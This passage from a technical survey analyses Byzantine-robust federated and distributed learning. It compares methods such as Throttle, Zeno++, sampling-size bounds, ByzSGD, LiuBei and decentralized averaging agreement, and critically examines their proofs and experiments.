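Adding a trimming step improves the result when λ is small. The server keeps the vectors closest to the weighted median, up to a share 1−λ of the total weight, and averages them. Trimming multiplies the factor above by λ, again up to a constant, so the factor falls to zero as the Byzantine share does.

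Weighting by the number of updates makes sense because an honest client's estimate of the gradient becomes more precise as it sends more updates. The client corrects its previous estimate with new data instead of starting afresh, so each estimate draws on its whole history. After $s_i$ updates, the variance of its error is at most $\tilde\sigma^2/s_i$, where $\tilde\sigma^2$ depends on the sampling noise and on how much the client's delays vary. An honest client with 100 updates therefore has a much more precise estimate than one with two.

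After T updates, the expected loss exceeds the best possible loss by at most a term that shrinks like 1/T, plus a term of order

$$D\,\tilde\sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{1+c_\lambda n}{T}},$$

where D is the diameter of the set of allowed models. Both terms vanish with more updates, even if Byzantine clients keep attacking. Earlier asynchronous methods did not have this property, and their bounds also grew with the number of model parameters.

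However, the theorem requires a convex loss, which rules out neural networks, and it requires all honest clients to draw their data from the same distribution. If their distributions differ, weighting by speed makes the model fit the fast hospitals' patients. The theorem also requires each client's longest delay to be at most a fixed multiple of its shortest, so it does not cover an honest hospital that stops answering. In practice, such a hospital would probably do little harm. If it left after sending 20 of the first 1,000 updates, its old vector would have 2% of the weight at that point and 0.2% after 10,000 updates.

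Dahan and Levy tested the method on neural networks. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, eight of 17 clients were Byzantine and some clients reported far more often than others. The weighted rules were more accurate than the unweighted ones, whether attackers flipped labels or reversed gradients. But the simulation fixed the Byzantine share of updates in advance, at a nominal 30% or 40%, so attackers could not raise it by sending updates more often.

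### Throttle: limiting each client's influence

This approach is weak because nothing enforces the assumption that λ < 1/2. A Byzantine client chooses how often to report, and with enough updates it holds most of the weight. Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling*, reject the assumption for this reason. They also found that the published code for Dahan and Levy's method rounds a Byzantine share of 40% down to every third update, so experiments run with that setting test 33% instead.

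Their method, Throttle, accepts any number of updates from a client but gives repeated ones less and less weight. It works in rounds.

1. At the start of a round, all clients begin computing from the same model.
2. When a client reports for the first time in the round, the server applies its update with weight 1/n and sends it the new model.
3. The client's later updates in the same round have weights 1/q, 1/q², 1/q³ and so on, for a fixed q > 1.
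4. Once all n clients have reported at least once, the server ends the round. It sends everyone the current model, tells them to discard any unfinished work and resets the weights.

However many updates a client sends, its total weight in one round stays below

$$\frac1n+\frac1q+\frac1{q^2}+\cdots\ =\ \frac1n+\frac1{q-1}.$$

Throttle approaches synchronous training, where each client counts once per round, as q grows. It becomes plain asynchronous training as q approaches 1, except for the restarts and the small weight of first updates.

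A Byzantine client could send one enormous vector, and the weights alone would not prevent the damage, so the server shortens repeated updates that exceed a fixed length. It cannot apply a robust rule such as a median to first updates, because they arrive one at a time. Otsuka and colleagues prove that no fixed rule can treat each update separately, average the results and still be robust. If all n clients send the same vector, the output must be that vector, so the rule has to leave every vector unchanged. The output is then the plain average, which one Byzantine client can move anywhere. The server needs additional information, so Throttle uses the average of the previous round's first updates as a reference point and shortens the new update's difference from it. One first update can then move the result by at most the length limit divided by n.

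Even with a limit on each client's weight, Byzantine clients can outweigh honest ones. With 40 hospitals and q = 1.5, one client's weight can reach almost 2.025. Ten Byzantine hospitals that flood the server can reach a total weight of about 20, while 30 slow, honest hospitals that each report only once total 0.75. Keeping the Byzantine total below the honest one in this case would require q to exceed 21, at which point the method is close to synchronous.

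The weights also favour fast honest clients more than plain asynchronous training does. With q = 1.5, a hospital's second update in a round has a weight of 0.67, about 27 times that of its first. A hospital that reports ten times has a total weight of 1.97, 79 times that of one that reports once, whereas in plain asynchronous training the ratio would be 10. This hardly matters when all clients sample the same data, as Otsuka and colleagues assume, but it would matter for a slow hospital with unusual patients.

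Their convergence theorem also assumes that no honest gradient is longer than some limit G. One part of the error bound, which more rounds do not remove, is proportional to

$$\frac{G^2f^2}{(q-1)^2}\,\theta,$$

where θ is the number of rounds divided by the total number of effective steps, which adds up the weights of the updates. Since a round contains at most 1+n/(q−1) effective steps, θ cannot be smaller than the inverse of that number. With 20 clients, f = 5 and q = 1.5, this part is at least 2.4G², even before multiplying by a constant that is larger than 1 in the proof. But the squared length of the true gradient can never exceed G² by assumption, so the theorem guarantees nothing at this setting, which is one of those in the experiments.

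The experimental results are better than the theorem suggests. Training on MNIST included five Byzantine clients, out of a total of 25 according to the main text or 20 according to the appendix. In the flooding tests, the Byzantine clients sent vectors of length 10, which made up between 33% and 94% of all updates. Throttle stayed highly accurate throughout, while several of the other methods became much less accurate. Kardam reached only 70.3% accuracy without any attack, compared with about 99% for the others.

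Throttle did badly under one attack that involved no flooding. The Byzantine clients sent a third of the updates, and each was −6 times the average of the latest honest updates. Throttle reached 59.6% and 61.5% with its two settings of q, compared with 96.0% for BASGD with momentum and 94.0% for Dahan and Levy's method with the geometric median. Otsuka and colleagues expect momentum would narrow the gap, but have not yet combined the two.

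Without Byzantine clients, throttling sped up training. On a least-squares problem with 40 workers, the remaining error was about 20 to 50 times smaller than in plain asynchronous training after the same number of computed gradients. Otsuka and colleagues attribute this to the larger step size that throttling allows.

### A silent client can freeze Throttle

Throttle's rounds end only when all n clients have reported. If one never does, the weights never reset. The other clients keep sending updates, but these count for less and less. With q = 1.5, a client's eleventh update in a round has a weight of 0.017, and its 21st has 0.0003. In a system of 40 hospitals, the other 39 hospitals' updates in that round have a total weight of less than 79, however many they send, so the model soon stops changing. With q = 1.1 the limit is about 391, so the model still stops changing, but later.

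A single Byzantine client that does nothing, or a single honest client that leaves the system, can therefore end training. The convergence theorem does not rule this out, because its bound depends on the number of effective steps, which stays below a fixed limit if a round never ends.

Otsuka and colleagues provide no time-out and no rule for removing a client that has stopped answering. In their closest test to this case, one of the 40 workers slept after each gradient for 100 times as long as it had spent computing. This had little effect on the error after a given number of gradients, although training became less stable at q = 1.5. The test was milder than the factor of 100 suggests, because the slow worker still sent 1.7% of all updates, where an equal share would be 2.5%. The comparison also did not measure how long training took.

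The server could instead end a round after n−f clients have reported. Silent Byzantine clients then couldn't block it, but up to f of those n−f first updates might be Byzantine. The robust rule for first updates requires fewer than half of them to be Byzantine, so n−f would have to be more than 2f, which again means n ≥ 3f+1. Otsuka and colleagues have not analysed this version.

### Checking updates against the server's own data

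Zeno++, by Xie and colleagues, gives the server a small validation dataset, so it doesn't need to count updates. The server accepts an update if it is likely to reduce the loss on these data. It needs no value for f, no honest majority and no limit on delays. It also doesn't need to know which client sent an update, so an attacker gains nothing by opening extra accounts.

The server computes a gradient v on its validation data and refreshes it every k updates. When an update g arrives, the server rescales it to the length of v and accepts it if

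$$\gamma\langle v,g\rangle-\rho\lVert g\rVert^2\ \ge\ -\gamma\varepsilon .$$

Here γ is the step size, and ρ and ε set how strict the test is. The first term estimates how much the step would reduce the validation loss, and the second penalises long steps. Because g and v now have the same length, the condition depends only on that length and the angle between them:

$$\cos\angle(v,g)\ \ge\ \frac{\rho}{\gamma}-\frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert v\rVert^2}.$$

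With the values Xie and colleagues used, the right side is 0.02 − 0.1/‖v‖². If v has length 1, the server accepts any update within about 95° of v, so the test mainly rejects updates that point backwards. If v is shorter than about 0.31, as it may be late in training, every update passes. Rescaling limits the harm, because each step is then at most about 0.31γ long.

In the Zeno++ experiments, the server had 2,500 images from CIFAR-10 and ten workers shared the other 47,500. When four workers sent gradients multiplied by −10, Zeno++ trained only slightly more slowly than asynchronous training without an attack. With eight Byzantine workers, it was slower but still made progress, which no rule based on an honest majority could guarantee. Training on the server's 2,500 images alone gave a much worse model, so the workers' updates did improve the result.

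However, the test rejected about half of the honest gradients. It also added a little to the server's work. Once every ten updates, the server computed a validation gradient on 128 images, which took about a tenth of the computation the workers did for those updates.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2022) propose another asynchronous defence, *AFLGuard*, which also relies on trusted data at the server. They report that it withstands attacks that lower overall accuracy and attacks aimed at particular predictions, including attacks adapted to the defence. According to Dahan and Levy, its convergence guarantee covers only convex losses, and neither AFLGuard nor Zeno++ has a proof that its error vanishes as the honest clients contribute more data.

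The biggest difficulty may be obtaining the validation data. The proof for Zeno++ requires validation gradients to stay close to those of the clients' combined data, so scans from one hospital might not be enough for a group of 40. Xie and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could supply the dataset, or that trusted clients could upload some of their own data with added noise. But federated learning is meant to avoid such uploads, and Yang and Li warn that storing the data on the server increases the risk of privacy leaks and may create legal problems.

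## Choosing f and the sample size when clients are drawn at random

A group of 40 hospitals can plan for a round in which all ten Byzantine members take part, but a service with a million phones can't plan for the equivalent worst case. If a tenth of the phones are Byzantine, f is 100,000 and 2f+1 is 200,001, but the server typically selects between 50 and 5,000 phones per round. Such small samples can work only because the server picks phones at random, so a sample rarely contains a much larger share of Byzantine phones than the population does. Training takes many rounds, though, and a single sample with too many Byzantine phones may be enough to ruin it.

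### How a rare bad sample becomes likely

Suppose 15 of 150 clients are Byzantine and the server selects five at random in each round. Filtering fails if three or more of the five are Byzantine, which happens with a probability of about 0.7%. If q is this probability for one round, the probability of at least one such sample in T rounds is

$$1-(1-q)^T,$$

or 52% after 100 rounds and 97% after 500. One bad round can undo all the earlier ones, because a Byzantine majority can move the model anywhere.

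In the extreme case, the server selects one client per round. Training then stays safe for $T$ rounds with probability $(1-f/n)^T$, which falls below one half after seven rounds for these 150 clients.

### The sample-size condition

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, worked out how large the sample must be. The server needs a second limit besides f, the in-sample bound $\hat f$, which is the number of Byzantine updates its aggregation rule can withstand in one round. The share $\hat f/m$ must be larger than the population share f/n but smaller than one half. All T samples then stay within the bound with probability at least p if

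$$m\ \ge\ \min\left\{n,\ \frac{\ln\bigl(T/(1-p)\bigr)}{D(\hat f/m,\ f/n)}\right\},$$

$$D(\alpha,\beta)=\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{\beta}+(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\beta}.$$

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how surprising it would be to find a Byzantine share α in a random sample from a population where the share is β. It is zero when α = β and grows as they move apart. The condition follows in three steps.

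1. The probability that a sample of m clients has a Byzantine share of α or more is at most $e^{-mD(\alpha,\beta)}$.
2. The probability that this happens in at least one of T rounds is at most T times as large.
3. Setting $T e^{-mD}\le 1-p$ and solving for m gives the condition.

Since m and $\hat f$ depend on each other, Allouah and colleagues also give a threshold above which a suitable $\hat f$ always exists:

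$$m_{\text{th}}=\left\lceil\frac{\ln\bigl(4T/(1-p)\bigr)}{D(1/2,\ f/n)}\right\rceil+2 .$$

For 150 clients, 15 of them Byzantine, 500 rounds and a success probability of 0.99, the divergence D(0.5, 0.1) is about 0.511 and ln(200,000) is about 12.2. The quotient is 23.9, so the server needs 24 + 2 = 26 clients per round. The in-sample bound is 11. (The condition as written gives 12, but its proof makes samples with 12 *or more* Byzantine clients rare enough, so a rule that withstands 11 will do.)

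In such a small system, random sampling barely reduces the number of updates needed. No sample can contain more than 15 Byzantine clients, so 2f+1 = 31 would always be safe. But the threshold depends on the Byzantine share rather than the total number of clients, so 26 is also enough for a million phones of which 100,000 are Byzantine. The threshold grows slowly with the number of rounds, to 29 for 1,500 and 41 for a million, but quickly as the Byzantine share approaches one half. At 40%, the server needs about 600 clients.

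The calculation covers the clients the server selects, which may differ from those that answer first. If selected clients may stay silent, the sample must also satisfy $m\ge 3\hat f+1$, which requires 49 clients when 10% of a large population is Byzantine.

If 30 of the 150 clients are Byzantine, the divergence drops to 0.223 and the threshold rises to 57. Allouah and colleagues tested this case on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided among clients by writer. They tried samples from one to 56 clients, in steps of five, and training failed with fewer than 30. The formula overestimates the sample size needed because it uses an upper limit on the probability of a bad sample. An exact count gives 29 clients for the same 99% success probability. When only 15 clients are Byzantine, the exact count gives 15 instead of 26.

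The experiment tested the chance of drawing too many Byzantine clients more than the strength of an attack, because the researchers reset the whole model to zero whenever a sample contained more of them than the bound allowed. By an exact count, the probability of at least one reset in 500 rounds was about 61% with samples of 21 clients, 6% with 26 and 2% with 31, so the true cutoff may be somewhat below 30. Allouah and colleagues also proved that training fails if the sample is much too small, but for these numbers the proof rules out only samples of up to three clients.

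### When larger samples stop helping

With a sample of 26 clients, the server can filter updates, but the result is not very accurate. Such a sample contains 2.6 Byzantine clients on average, yet a trimmed mean has to remove 11 values at each end and average the remaining four. The smallest possible robustness coefficient is $\hat f/(m-2\hat f)$, which is the earlier lower bound applied to the sample. The table gives the in-sample bound that follows from the condition for a large population with a 10% Byzantine share, 500 rounds and p = 0.99.

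| Sample size m | In-sample bound | Share of the sample | Smallest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 11 | 42% | 2.75 |
| 50 | 17 | 34% | 1.06 |
| 100 | 26 | 26% | 0.54 |
| 200 | 42 | 21% | 0.36 |
| 369 | 66 | 18% | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 146 | 15% | 0.21 |

The in-sample share can never fall below the population's 10%, where the smallest possible κ is 0.125. Most of the improvement therefore comes early. Allouah and colleagues define a second threshold,

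$$m_{\text{opt}}=\left\lceil\max\left\{\frac{1}{(1/2-f/n)^2},\ \frac{3}{f/n}\right\}\ln\frac{4T}{1-p}\right\rceil+2,$$

beyond which the error is within a constant factor of the best possible. For a 10% share this is 369 clients, and for 20% it is 186. They conclude that when a fifth of 1,000 clients are Byzantine, sampling about 20% of the clients is enough.

The constant factor makes this threshold imprecise. If 20% of clients are Byzantine, any in-sample share below one half is less than 2.5 times the population's, so a much smaller sample would also count as order-optimal. The table better shows how much a larger sample helps.

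Sampling clients also makes gradient noise harder to remove. Momentum averages a client's gradients over many rounds, but a phone in a large population may take part only a few times. Allouah and colleagues instead have each client take K small local steps before sending its update. The update then averages K gradients, which cuts the variance of the noise that Byzantine clients can exploit from σ² to about σ²/K. This averaging does not remove the differences between clients' datasets. In the paper's experiments, more local steps improved accuracy under the stronger attacks.

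### Clipping gradient differences

A server can also allow some samples to have a Byzantine majority and limit the damage they do. In *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023) do this by having clients send the changes in their gradients. The server keeps a running estimate of the gradient and uses it to update the model.

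1. In most rounds, the server selects a small sample. Each client computes its gradient at the new model and at the previous one, on the same data, and sends the difference.
2. The server shortens every difference that is longer than $\lambda=2L\lVert w^{t+1}-w^{t}\rVert$, where L is the earlier limit on how quickly gradients change.
3. It combines the shortened differences with a robust rule and adds the result to its estimate.
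4. Occasionally, with a small probability r, it selects a larger sample, asks for full gradients and replaces its estimate with their robust aggregate.

If L is 5 and the model has just moved by 0.01, an honest client's difference is at most 0.05 long, which is below the limit of 0.1, so clipping doesn't change it. A sample made up entirely of Byzantine clients can change the estimate by only about 0.1. The larger round then removes the accumulated error. That round does need an honest majority, and for a rule that tolerates any Byzantine minority this again means 2f+1 clients, or 31 of the 150.

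With this method, bad samples slow training instead of destroying it, because the proof requires smaller steps when bad samples are more frequent. The method works even if the server normally selects only one client.

Malinovsky and colleagues tested it with an attack designed for random sampling. Whenever Byzantine clients made up a majority of the sample, they sent a vector that pulled the model back to its starting point, and otherwise they behaved honestly. The task was a simple classification problem with 15 honest and five Byzantine clients, all of which had the full dataset. The server sampled four clients per round, so the attackers had a majority in only about one round in 31. The attack still kept the model near its starting point when the server didn't use clipping, whereas training with clipping converged to the exact solution.

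When clients have different data, the proven bound on the error that remains after many rounds is proportional to G²/r, where G² is the heterogeneity limit. Allouah and colleagues object that r has to be roughly one divided by the number of examples per client to keep the computation manageable. With 500 examples per client, the bound would be about 500 times as large as with full gradients in every round. For neural networks, Malinovsky and colleagues clip differences in momentum instead, but they have no proof for that version.

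### Aggregating stored momentum

The earlier idea of storing a vector for every client lets the server filter all n clients' vectors even if it hears from only a few. The algorithm in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, called DeMoA, selects each client independently with probability π. In every round, it updates the stored vector $v_i$ of each client i:

$$v_i^{t}=\begin{cases}(1-\alpha\pi)\,v_i^{t-1}+\alpha\,g_i^{t}&\text{if the server selected client } i,\\(1-\alpha\pi)\,v_i^{t-1}&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

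Here $g_i^t$ is the client's new gradient and α sets how quickly the vector changes. The server then applies a robust rule to all n vectors, so the Byzantine share is always f/n. The first round must include every client so that the server has a vector stored for each one.

The server shrinks every stored vector in each round, including those of absent clients. With π = 0.1 and α = 0.9, a vector that receives no new gradient keeps 91% of its length after one round and 39% after ten. If the server shrank only the vectors of sampled clients, the shrinking would depend on the random draw, which would add noise.

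The proven error that remains after many rounds is of order c(f/n)G², where c describes the quality of the aggregation rule. Unlike the bound for clipping, it does not get worse when the server samples fewer clients. But the theorem also limits the Byzantine share:

$$\frac fn\ <\ \min\left\{\frac12,\ \frac{1}{60\,c\,\bigl(B^2+\alpha(1-\pi)\bigr)}\right\},$$

where B describes how much the clients' disagreement grows with the gradient, as before. The paper calls this condition mild, because the limit does not fall to zero as π does. Its own example suggests otherwise. With c = 10, B = 0 and α = 1, a server that samples a tenth of the clients can tolerate fewer than one Byzantine client in 540. Long runs with noisy gradients use a smaller α, which relaxes the limit.

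The experiments far exceeded this limit, with five Byzantine clients out of 25. When the server sampled 10% of the clients, attackers outnumbered honest clients in about one round in 13. Robust rules that used only the current sample failed within the first pass through the CIFAR-10 images. DeMoA trained stably and reached the highest accuracy in most settings, although it did poorly with some aggregation rules. It was also more accurate than the version of clipping for neural networks, which was unstable when the clients' data differed. None of the five attacks was designed to exploit the stored vectors, and the researchers leave such attacks to future work.

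A system of 25 clients is also much smaller than a population of phones. If a server selects 50 phones out of a million each round, each phone takes part about once in 20,000 rounds, so its stored gradient would come from a long-outdated model. Storing a gradient of ten million four-byte values for every phone would take 40 terabytes. DeMoA seems better suited to a consortium whose members are often offline, and large populations probably still need samples above the threshold.

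### Estimating the Byzantine share

All these calculations start from f/n, which the designer has to guess. Research papers usually assume a high value. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) notes that papers on attacks assume up to 25% of clients are compromised, and papers on defences up to 50%. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so one attacker would have to control 250 million phones to reach 25%.

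They consider much smaller shares realistic. An attacker might tamper with the training data on 0.1% of clients, but control the software, and so the updates, on only 0.01%. Out of a billion phones, even these shares are a million and 100,000 phones. The table shows how the strongest attacks they tested affected a server that takes a plain average of the updates.

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | 0.1% with false data | 0.01% with false updates |
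|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that federated learning is highly robust in practice. With robust rules, compromising even 1% of clients lowered accuracy by less than one point in most settings. The results for false data support this conclusion, but those for false updates are less reassuring, since compromising one client in 10,000 lowered accuracy by up to ten points. The study also does not cover backdoors.

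The cost of an attack depends on whether the operator can recognise fake accounts. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) compares taking over real clients with creating fake ones, in a system of about 3,400 clients whose server shortens long updates. Taking over 170 real clients, a 5% share, costs an estimated $17,000 and lowers accuracy by 3.0 points. Creating enough fake clients for the same share costs only $179 and lowers accuracy by 1.4 points. A 30% share of fake clients costs $1,458 and lowers accuracy by 17 points. An estimate of f based on how hard it is to break into phones is therefore far too low for an app that anyone can join.

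### What a wrong f costs

Suppose the server selects 50 phones in each of 500 rounds. If 0.01% of the population is Byzantine, a bound of 1 Byzantine phone per sample is enough for a 99% success probability. If the designer instead assumes 10%, the bound rises to 17, and a trimmed mean discards 34 of the 50 values in every coordinate, even though at the true share of 0.01% more than 99% of samples contain no Byzantine phone. If the designer assumes 25%, no bound works, because the server would need to sample at least 87 phones per round.

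Shejwalkar and colleagues' comparison of aggregation rules on CIFAR-10 gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a server loses by discarding more updates. With 1,000 clients whose data differed, the trimmed mean reached 86.6%, the same as plain averaging. The coordinate-wise median, which is a trimmed mean with the highest possible f, reached 84.2%, and Krum, which keeps a single update, only 46.9%. Average accuracy over all test images can also hide which clients lose the most. Allouah and colleagues warn that filtering may discard minority perspectives that differ strongly from the norm, and a larger f allows the server to discard more of them.

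Setting f too low does less harm than setting it too high as long as no one attacks. But if fake accounts raised the Byzantine share to 5%, the server would draw more than one Byzantine client in about 72% of rounds. With f set to 1, the robust rule's guarantee would not hold in those rounds, even though 95% of the population was honest. An operator who cannot check identities therefore has good reason to choose a higher f.

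### Methods that do not ask for f

Some rules, such as the median, don't take f as an input, but they still need an honest majority, so the server needs a rough estimate of the Byzantine share to decide how many clients to select. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, the server learns its weights but still has to set how many can be above zero, and the natural choice is n−f. Clipping gradient differences also requires a known upper bound on the Byzantine share.

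Murata, Niwa and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Minimax Optimal Byzantine Robust Algorithm for Nonconvex Objectives*, propose a method called Momentum Screening, none of whose settings depend on the number of Byzantine clients. Its remaining error is of order

$$\left(\frac fn\right)^2\zeta_{\max}^2,$$

where f is now the actual number of Byzantine clients and $\zeta_{\max}$ is the largest distance between any honest client's gradient and the honest average. The error therefore adjusts to the attack that actually takes place, and nobody loses accuracy to a pessimistic guess.

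This bound improves on the usual (f/n)G² only if no honest client differs too much from the others. In the group of 40 hospitals with ten Byzantine members, suppose one honest hospital treats very different patients and the other 29 agree closely. Then $\zeta_{\max}^2$ is about 29 times G², and, ignoring constant factors, the new bound is about seven times the usual one. If all 30 honest hospitals differ from their average by the same amount, the new bound is a quarter of the usual one.

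## When the server may be faulty too

Every method so far relies on a trusted server. A Byzantine server can ignore the hospitals' updates and send out any model, so filtering the updates doesn't help. The obvious remedy is to run several servers, each with its own copy of the model. These copies must stay close to one another, so it matters again whether quorums overlap, which wasn't a concern with a single server.

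Let $n_s$ be the number of servers, $f_s$ the maximum number that may be Byzantine, and $m_s$ the number of models a participant collects from the servers. The symbols $n_w$, $f_w$ and $m_w$ are the same numbers for the clients, which this literature calls workers.

### Replicating the server by consensus

With $3f_s+1$ servers, a protocol such as PBFT lets the honest servers agree exactly on which updates belong to each round. Each honest server then runs the same filter on the same vectors and obtains the same model. As in Schneider's vote, a hospital can therefore accept a model once $f_s+1$ servers have sent it identical copies.

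*Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) describes this as impractical because the servers would have to exchange gradients and models constantly. The largest model in its tests takes up 239 megabytes, so every server would need about five gigabytes of data to get all 21 updates. This objection is strongest in a data centre, where workers send a gradient after every small batch. Hospitals that train for hours between rounds could probably handle the extra messages, but long delays could still halt training, as they can halt PBFT.

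### ByzSGD: medians of models

El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose an alternative, ByzSGD, which lets honest servers hold slightly different models. If gradients change at a rate of at most L, two models a distance ε apart have gradients that differ by at most Lε. A hospital's update is therefore still useful to a server whose model differs slightly from the one the hospital used.

1. All honest servers start from the same model and send their current copies to every worker.
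2. Each worker takes the coordinate-wise median of the first $m_s$ models it receives, computes a gradient there and sends it to every server.
3. Each server filters the first $m_w$ gradients and updates its own copy. It averages the $m_w-f_w$ gradients whose largest mutual distance is smallest, which needs only $2f_w+1$ gradients.
4. Every T steps, the servers also send their models to one another, and each replaces its copy with the median of the first $m_s$.

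The quorum sizes must satisfy

$$2f_s+2\le m_s\le n_s-f_s,\qquad 2f_w+1\le m_w\le n_w-f_w .$$

This requires $n_s\ge 3f_s+2$ servers and $n_w\ge 3f_w+1$ workers. (An appendix gives $3f_s+1$ servers, but then only $2f_s+1$ models would be guaranteed to arrive, one fewer than needed.) For the 40 hospitals with ten Byzantine members, each server can still wait for 21 to 30 updates. To tolerate one Byzantine server, the hospitals need five servers and a quorum of exactly four.

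The extra server is needed to make the honest servers' copies of the model converge. Suppose there were only four servers and quorums of three, and the honest servers held the one-parameter models 0, 0 and 1. The Byzantine server sends a very large positive number to the server at 1 and a very large negative number to the servers at 0. The server at 1 receives the large number and a 0, which with its own 1 give a median of 1. The servers at 0 likewise get a median of 0, so the gap never closes.

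Suppose there are five servers with quorums of four, the honest models are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the faulty server sends a huge number. If a server at 1 receives the models from both servers at 0, it has 0, 0, 1 and the huge number. The median of four values is the average of the middle two, so the server moves to 0.5. But if it receives models from the other server at 1 and only one server at 0, it has 0, 1, 1 and the huge number, so its median is still 1.

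The copies therefore get closer only when the right messages arrive first. El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume that every pattern of deliveries among honest servers has some minimum probability ρ, so a helpful pattern eventually occurs. An attacker who controls the network's delays could prevent such a pattern indefinitely.

In the smallest system, with $3f_s+2$ servers, ByzSGD's lower limit of $2f_s+2$ servers per quorum matches the formula for overlapping quorums, so any two quorums share an honest server. In larger systems, the lower limit doesn't guarantee a shared honest server, and the method depends even more on favourable deliveries. For example, with 40 servers and $f_s=10$, two quorums of 22 may share only four servers, all of which may be Byzantine.

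The proof has other weak points. It concludes that the gradient at every honest server's model tends to zero, but assumes that this gradient stays above a positive limit. These are consistent only if the theorem describes progress down to that limit. Part of the limit is proportional to the number of parameters divided by ρ, and ρ is at most 1/256 even with five servers, because they have 256 possible delivery patterns. The proof sketch for why medians bring the copies together assumes that $m_s$ is at most half the number of honest servers, which would raise the minimum to $5f_s+4$ servers. The five-server example shows that the copies can move closer without this condition. Finally, the theorem requires all workers to draw data from the same distribution.

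In experiments with up to 20 workers and six servers, the servers exchanged models every 333 steps. Standard, unprotected TensorFlow training reached 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 268 seconds. The slowest version of ByzSGD took about 32% longer, and its final accuracy was about 5% lower. The overhead in updates per second ranged from 28% to 220%, or from 24% to 176% for a synchronous version.

ByzSGD still reached high accuracy when one server reversed its model, replaced it with random numbers, set a tenth of the weights to zero or multiplied all weights by 1.035. None of these attacks depends on sending different models to different recipients, the behavior that makes the extra server necessary. False gradients did more damage. Accuracy fell from 67% to about 40% when eight workers made small, coordinated changes to their gradients.

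### LiuBei: checking one model at a time

In ByzSGD, every worker collects models from several servers at each step. LiuBei, the method in *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*, reduces this traffic by having each worker fetch one model and check it. The worker first estimates the next model by applying its own gradient to the current one. It then applies two filters to the model it fetched:

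- The Lipschitz filter, adapted from Kardam, computes a gradient at the fetched model and rejects the model if the gradient has changed too abruptly.
- The distance filter rejects a model that lies too far from the worker's own estimate.

If the model fails either test, the worker asks another server, making at most $f_s+1$ attempts. The servers still exchange models periodically. LiuBei requires a synchronous network, at least $3f_s+1$ servers and at least $2f_w+1$ workers. Taking a median of all the servers' models would require only $2f_s+1$ servers but would use more messages.

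LiuBei took about 24% longer to converge than unprotected training and lost about 5% in accuracy. It processed 70% more updates per second than GuanYu, an asynchronous method that also tolerates Byzantine servers. But its filters assume that all workers have similar data. A hospital with unusual patients predicts the next model poorly and might therefore reject an honest server's copy.

### Learning without any server

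The hospitals could also do without servers and send their updates directly to one another. In *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020) worked out how many Byzantine participants such a system can tolerate. The system has only one group, so n and f again refer to all participants.

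The honest participants need models that are close, but the models need not be identical. In approximate agreement, a standard problem in distributed computing, the outputs must be close and each must be a weighted average of honest inputs. For single numbers, 3f+1 participants are enough even in an asynchronous network. For vectors with d coordinates, the known method needs more than f(d+2) participants. With a million-parameter model, tolerating one Byzantine participant would therefore require over a million participants.

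*Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* replaces this requirement with a weaker one, averaging agreement. Let Δ be the largest distance between any two honest vectors. For any chosen N, a deterministic method must turn the honest inputs x into outputs y such that

$$\Delta(y)\le\frac{\Delta(x)}{2^N},\qquad \lVert\bar y-\bar x\rVert\le C\,\Delta(x).$$

The first condition brings the vectors together, and the second keeps their average near the honest average. The constant C does not depend on N. An output no longer has to be a weighted average of honest inputs, so coordinate-wise methods qualify.

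El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that averaging agreement and collaborative learning are equivalent. To learn, participants run averaging agreement on their gradients in each round, update their models, and then run it again on the models to keep them close together. Conversely, suppose each participant j holds a vector $x_j$ and uses the loss $\lVert\theta-x_j\rVert^2$. The average loss is lowest at the average of the vectors, so a method that solves collaborative learning can also solve averaging agreement. Any limit on one problem therefore applies to the other.

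In an asynchronous network, averaging agreement is impossible if n ≤ 3f. The earlier example of 30 hospitals with f = 10 shows why. Group A holds ten 0s, group B holds ten 1s, and group C has not answered.

- If B is Byzantine and C is honest but slow, and also holds 0s, all honest inputs are 0, so A must output 0.
- If A is Byzantine and C is honest but slow, and holds 1s, B must output 1.
- If C is Byzantine, A and B are both honest. A cannot distinguish this case from the first, nor B from the second, so A outputs 0 and B outputs 1. They are no closer than before.

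The tolerable share is therefore just under one third, the same as for a trusted server that cannot distinguish silent clients from slow ones. Removing the server does not raise the minimum, but it makes the methods more complicated. El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose two such methods.

| Method | Asynchronous | Synchronous | For f = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean with reliable broadcast | 3f+1 | 2f+1 | 31 or 21 |
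| Averaging the closest vectors | 6f+1 | 4f+1 | 61 or 41 |

Reliable broadcast is an exchange of messages that prevents a Byzantine participant from giving different vectors to different recipients. The participants also relay the vectors they receive until any two honest ones hold at least n−f in common. Without this relaying, with 40 hospitals and f = 10, two quorums of 30 could share as few as 20. Each participant then takes the trimmed mean, and they repeat the process until their vectors are close enough. The synchronous minimum of 2f+1 presumably requires signatures that recipients can pass on, since without them even approximate agreement needs more than two-thirds of participants to be honest.

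The second method needs more participants but has a better guarantee. When nearly all of them are honest, its C is at most 1.5 times the best possible. For the trimmed mean, the proven C is $4f/\sqrt{n-f}$, or 7.3 for the 40 hospitals, while the lower bound for a method that waits for $n-f$ vectors is $2f/(n-f)$, or 0.67. The 7.3 is probably too pessimistic, because with a single parameter the trimmed mean always stays within the range of the honest values.

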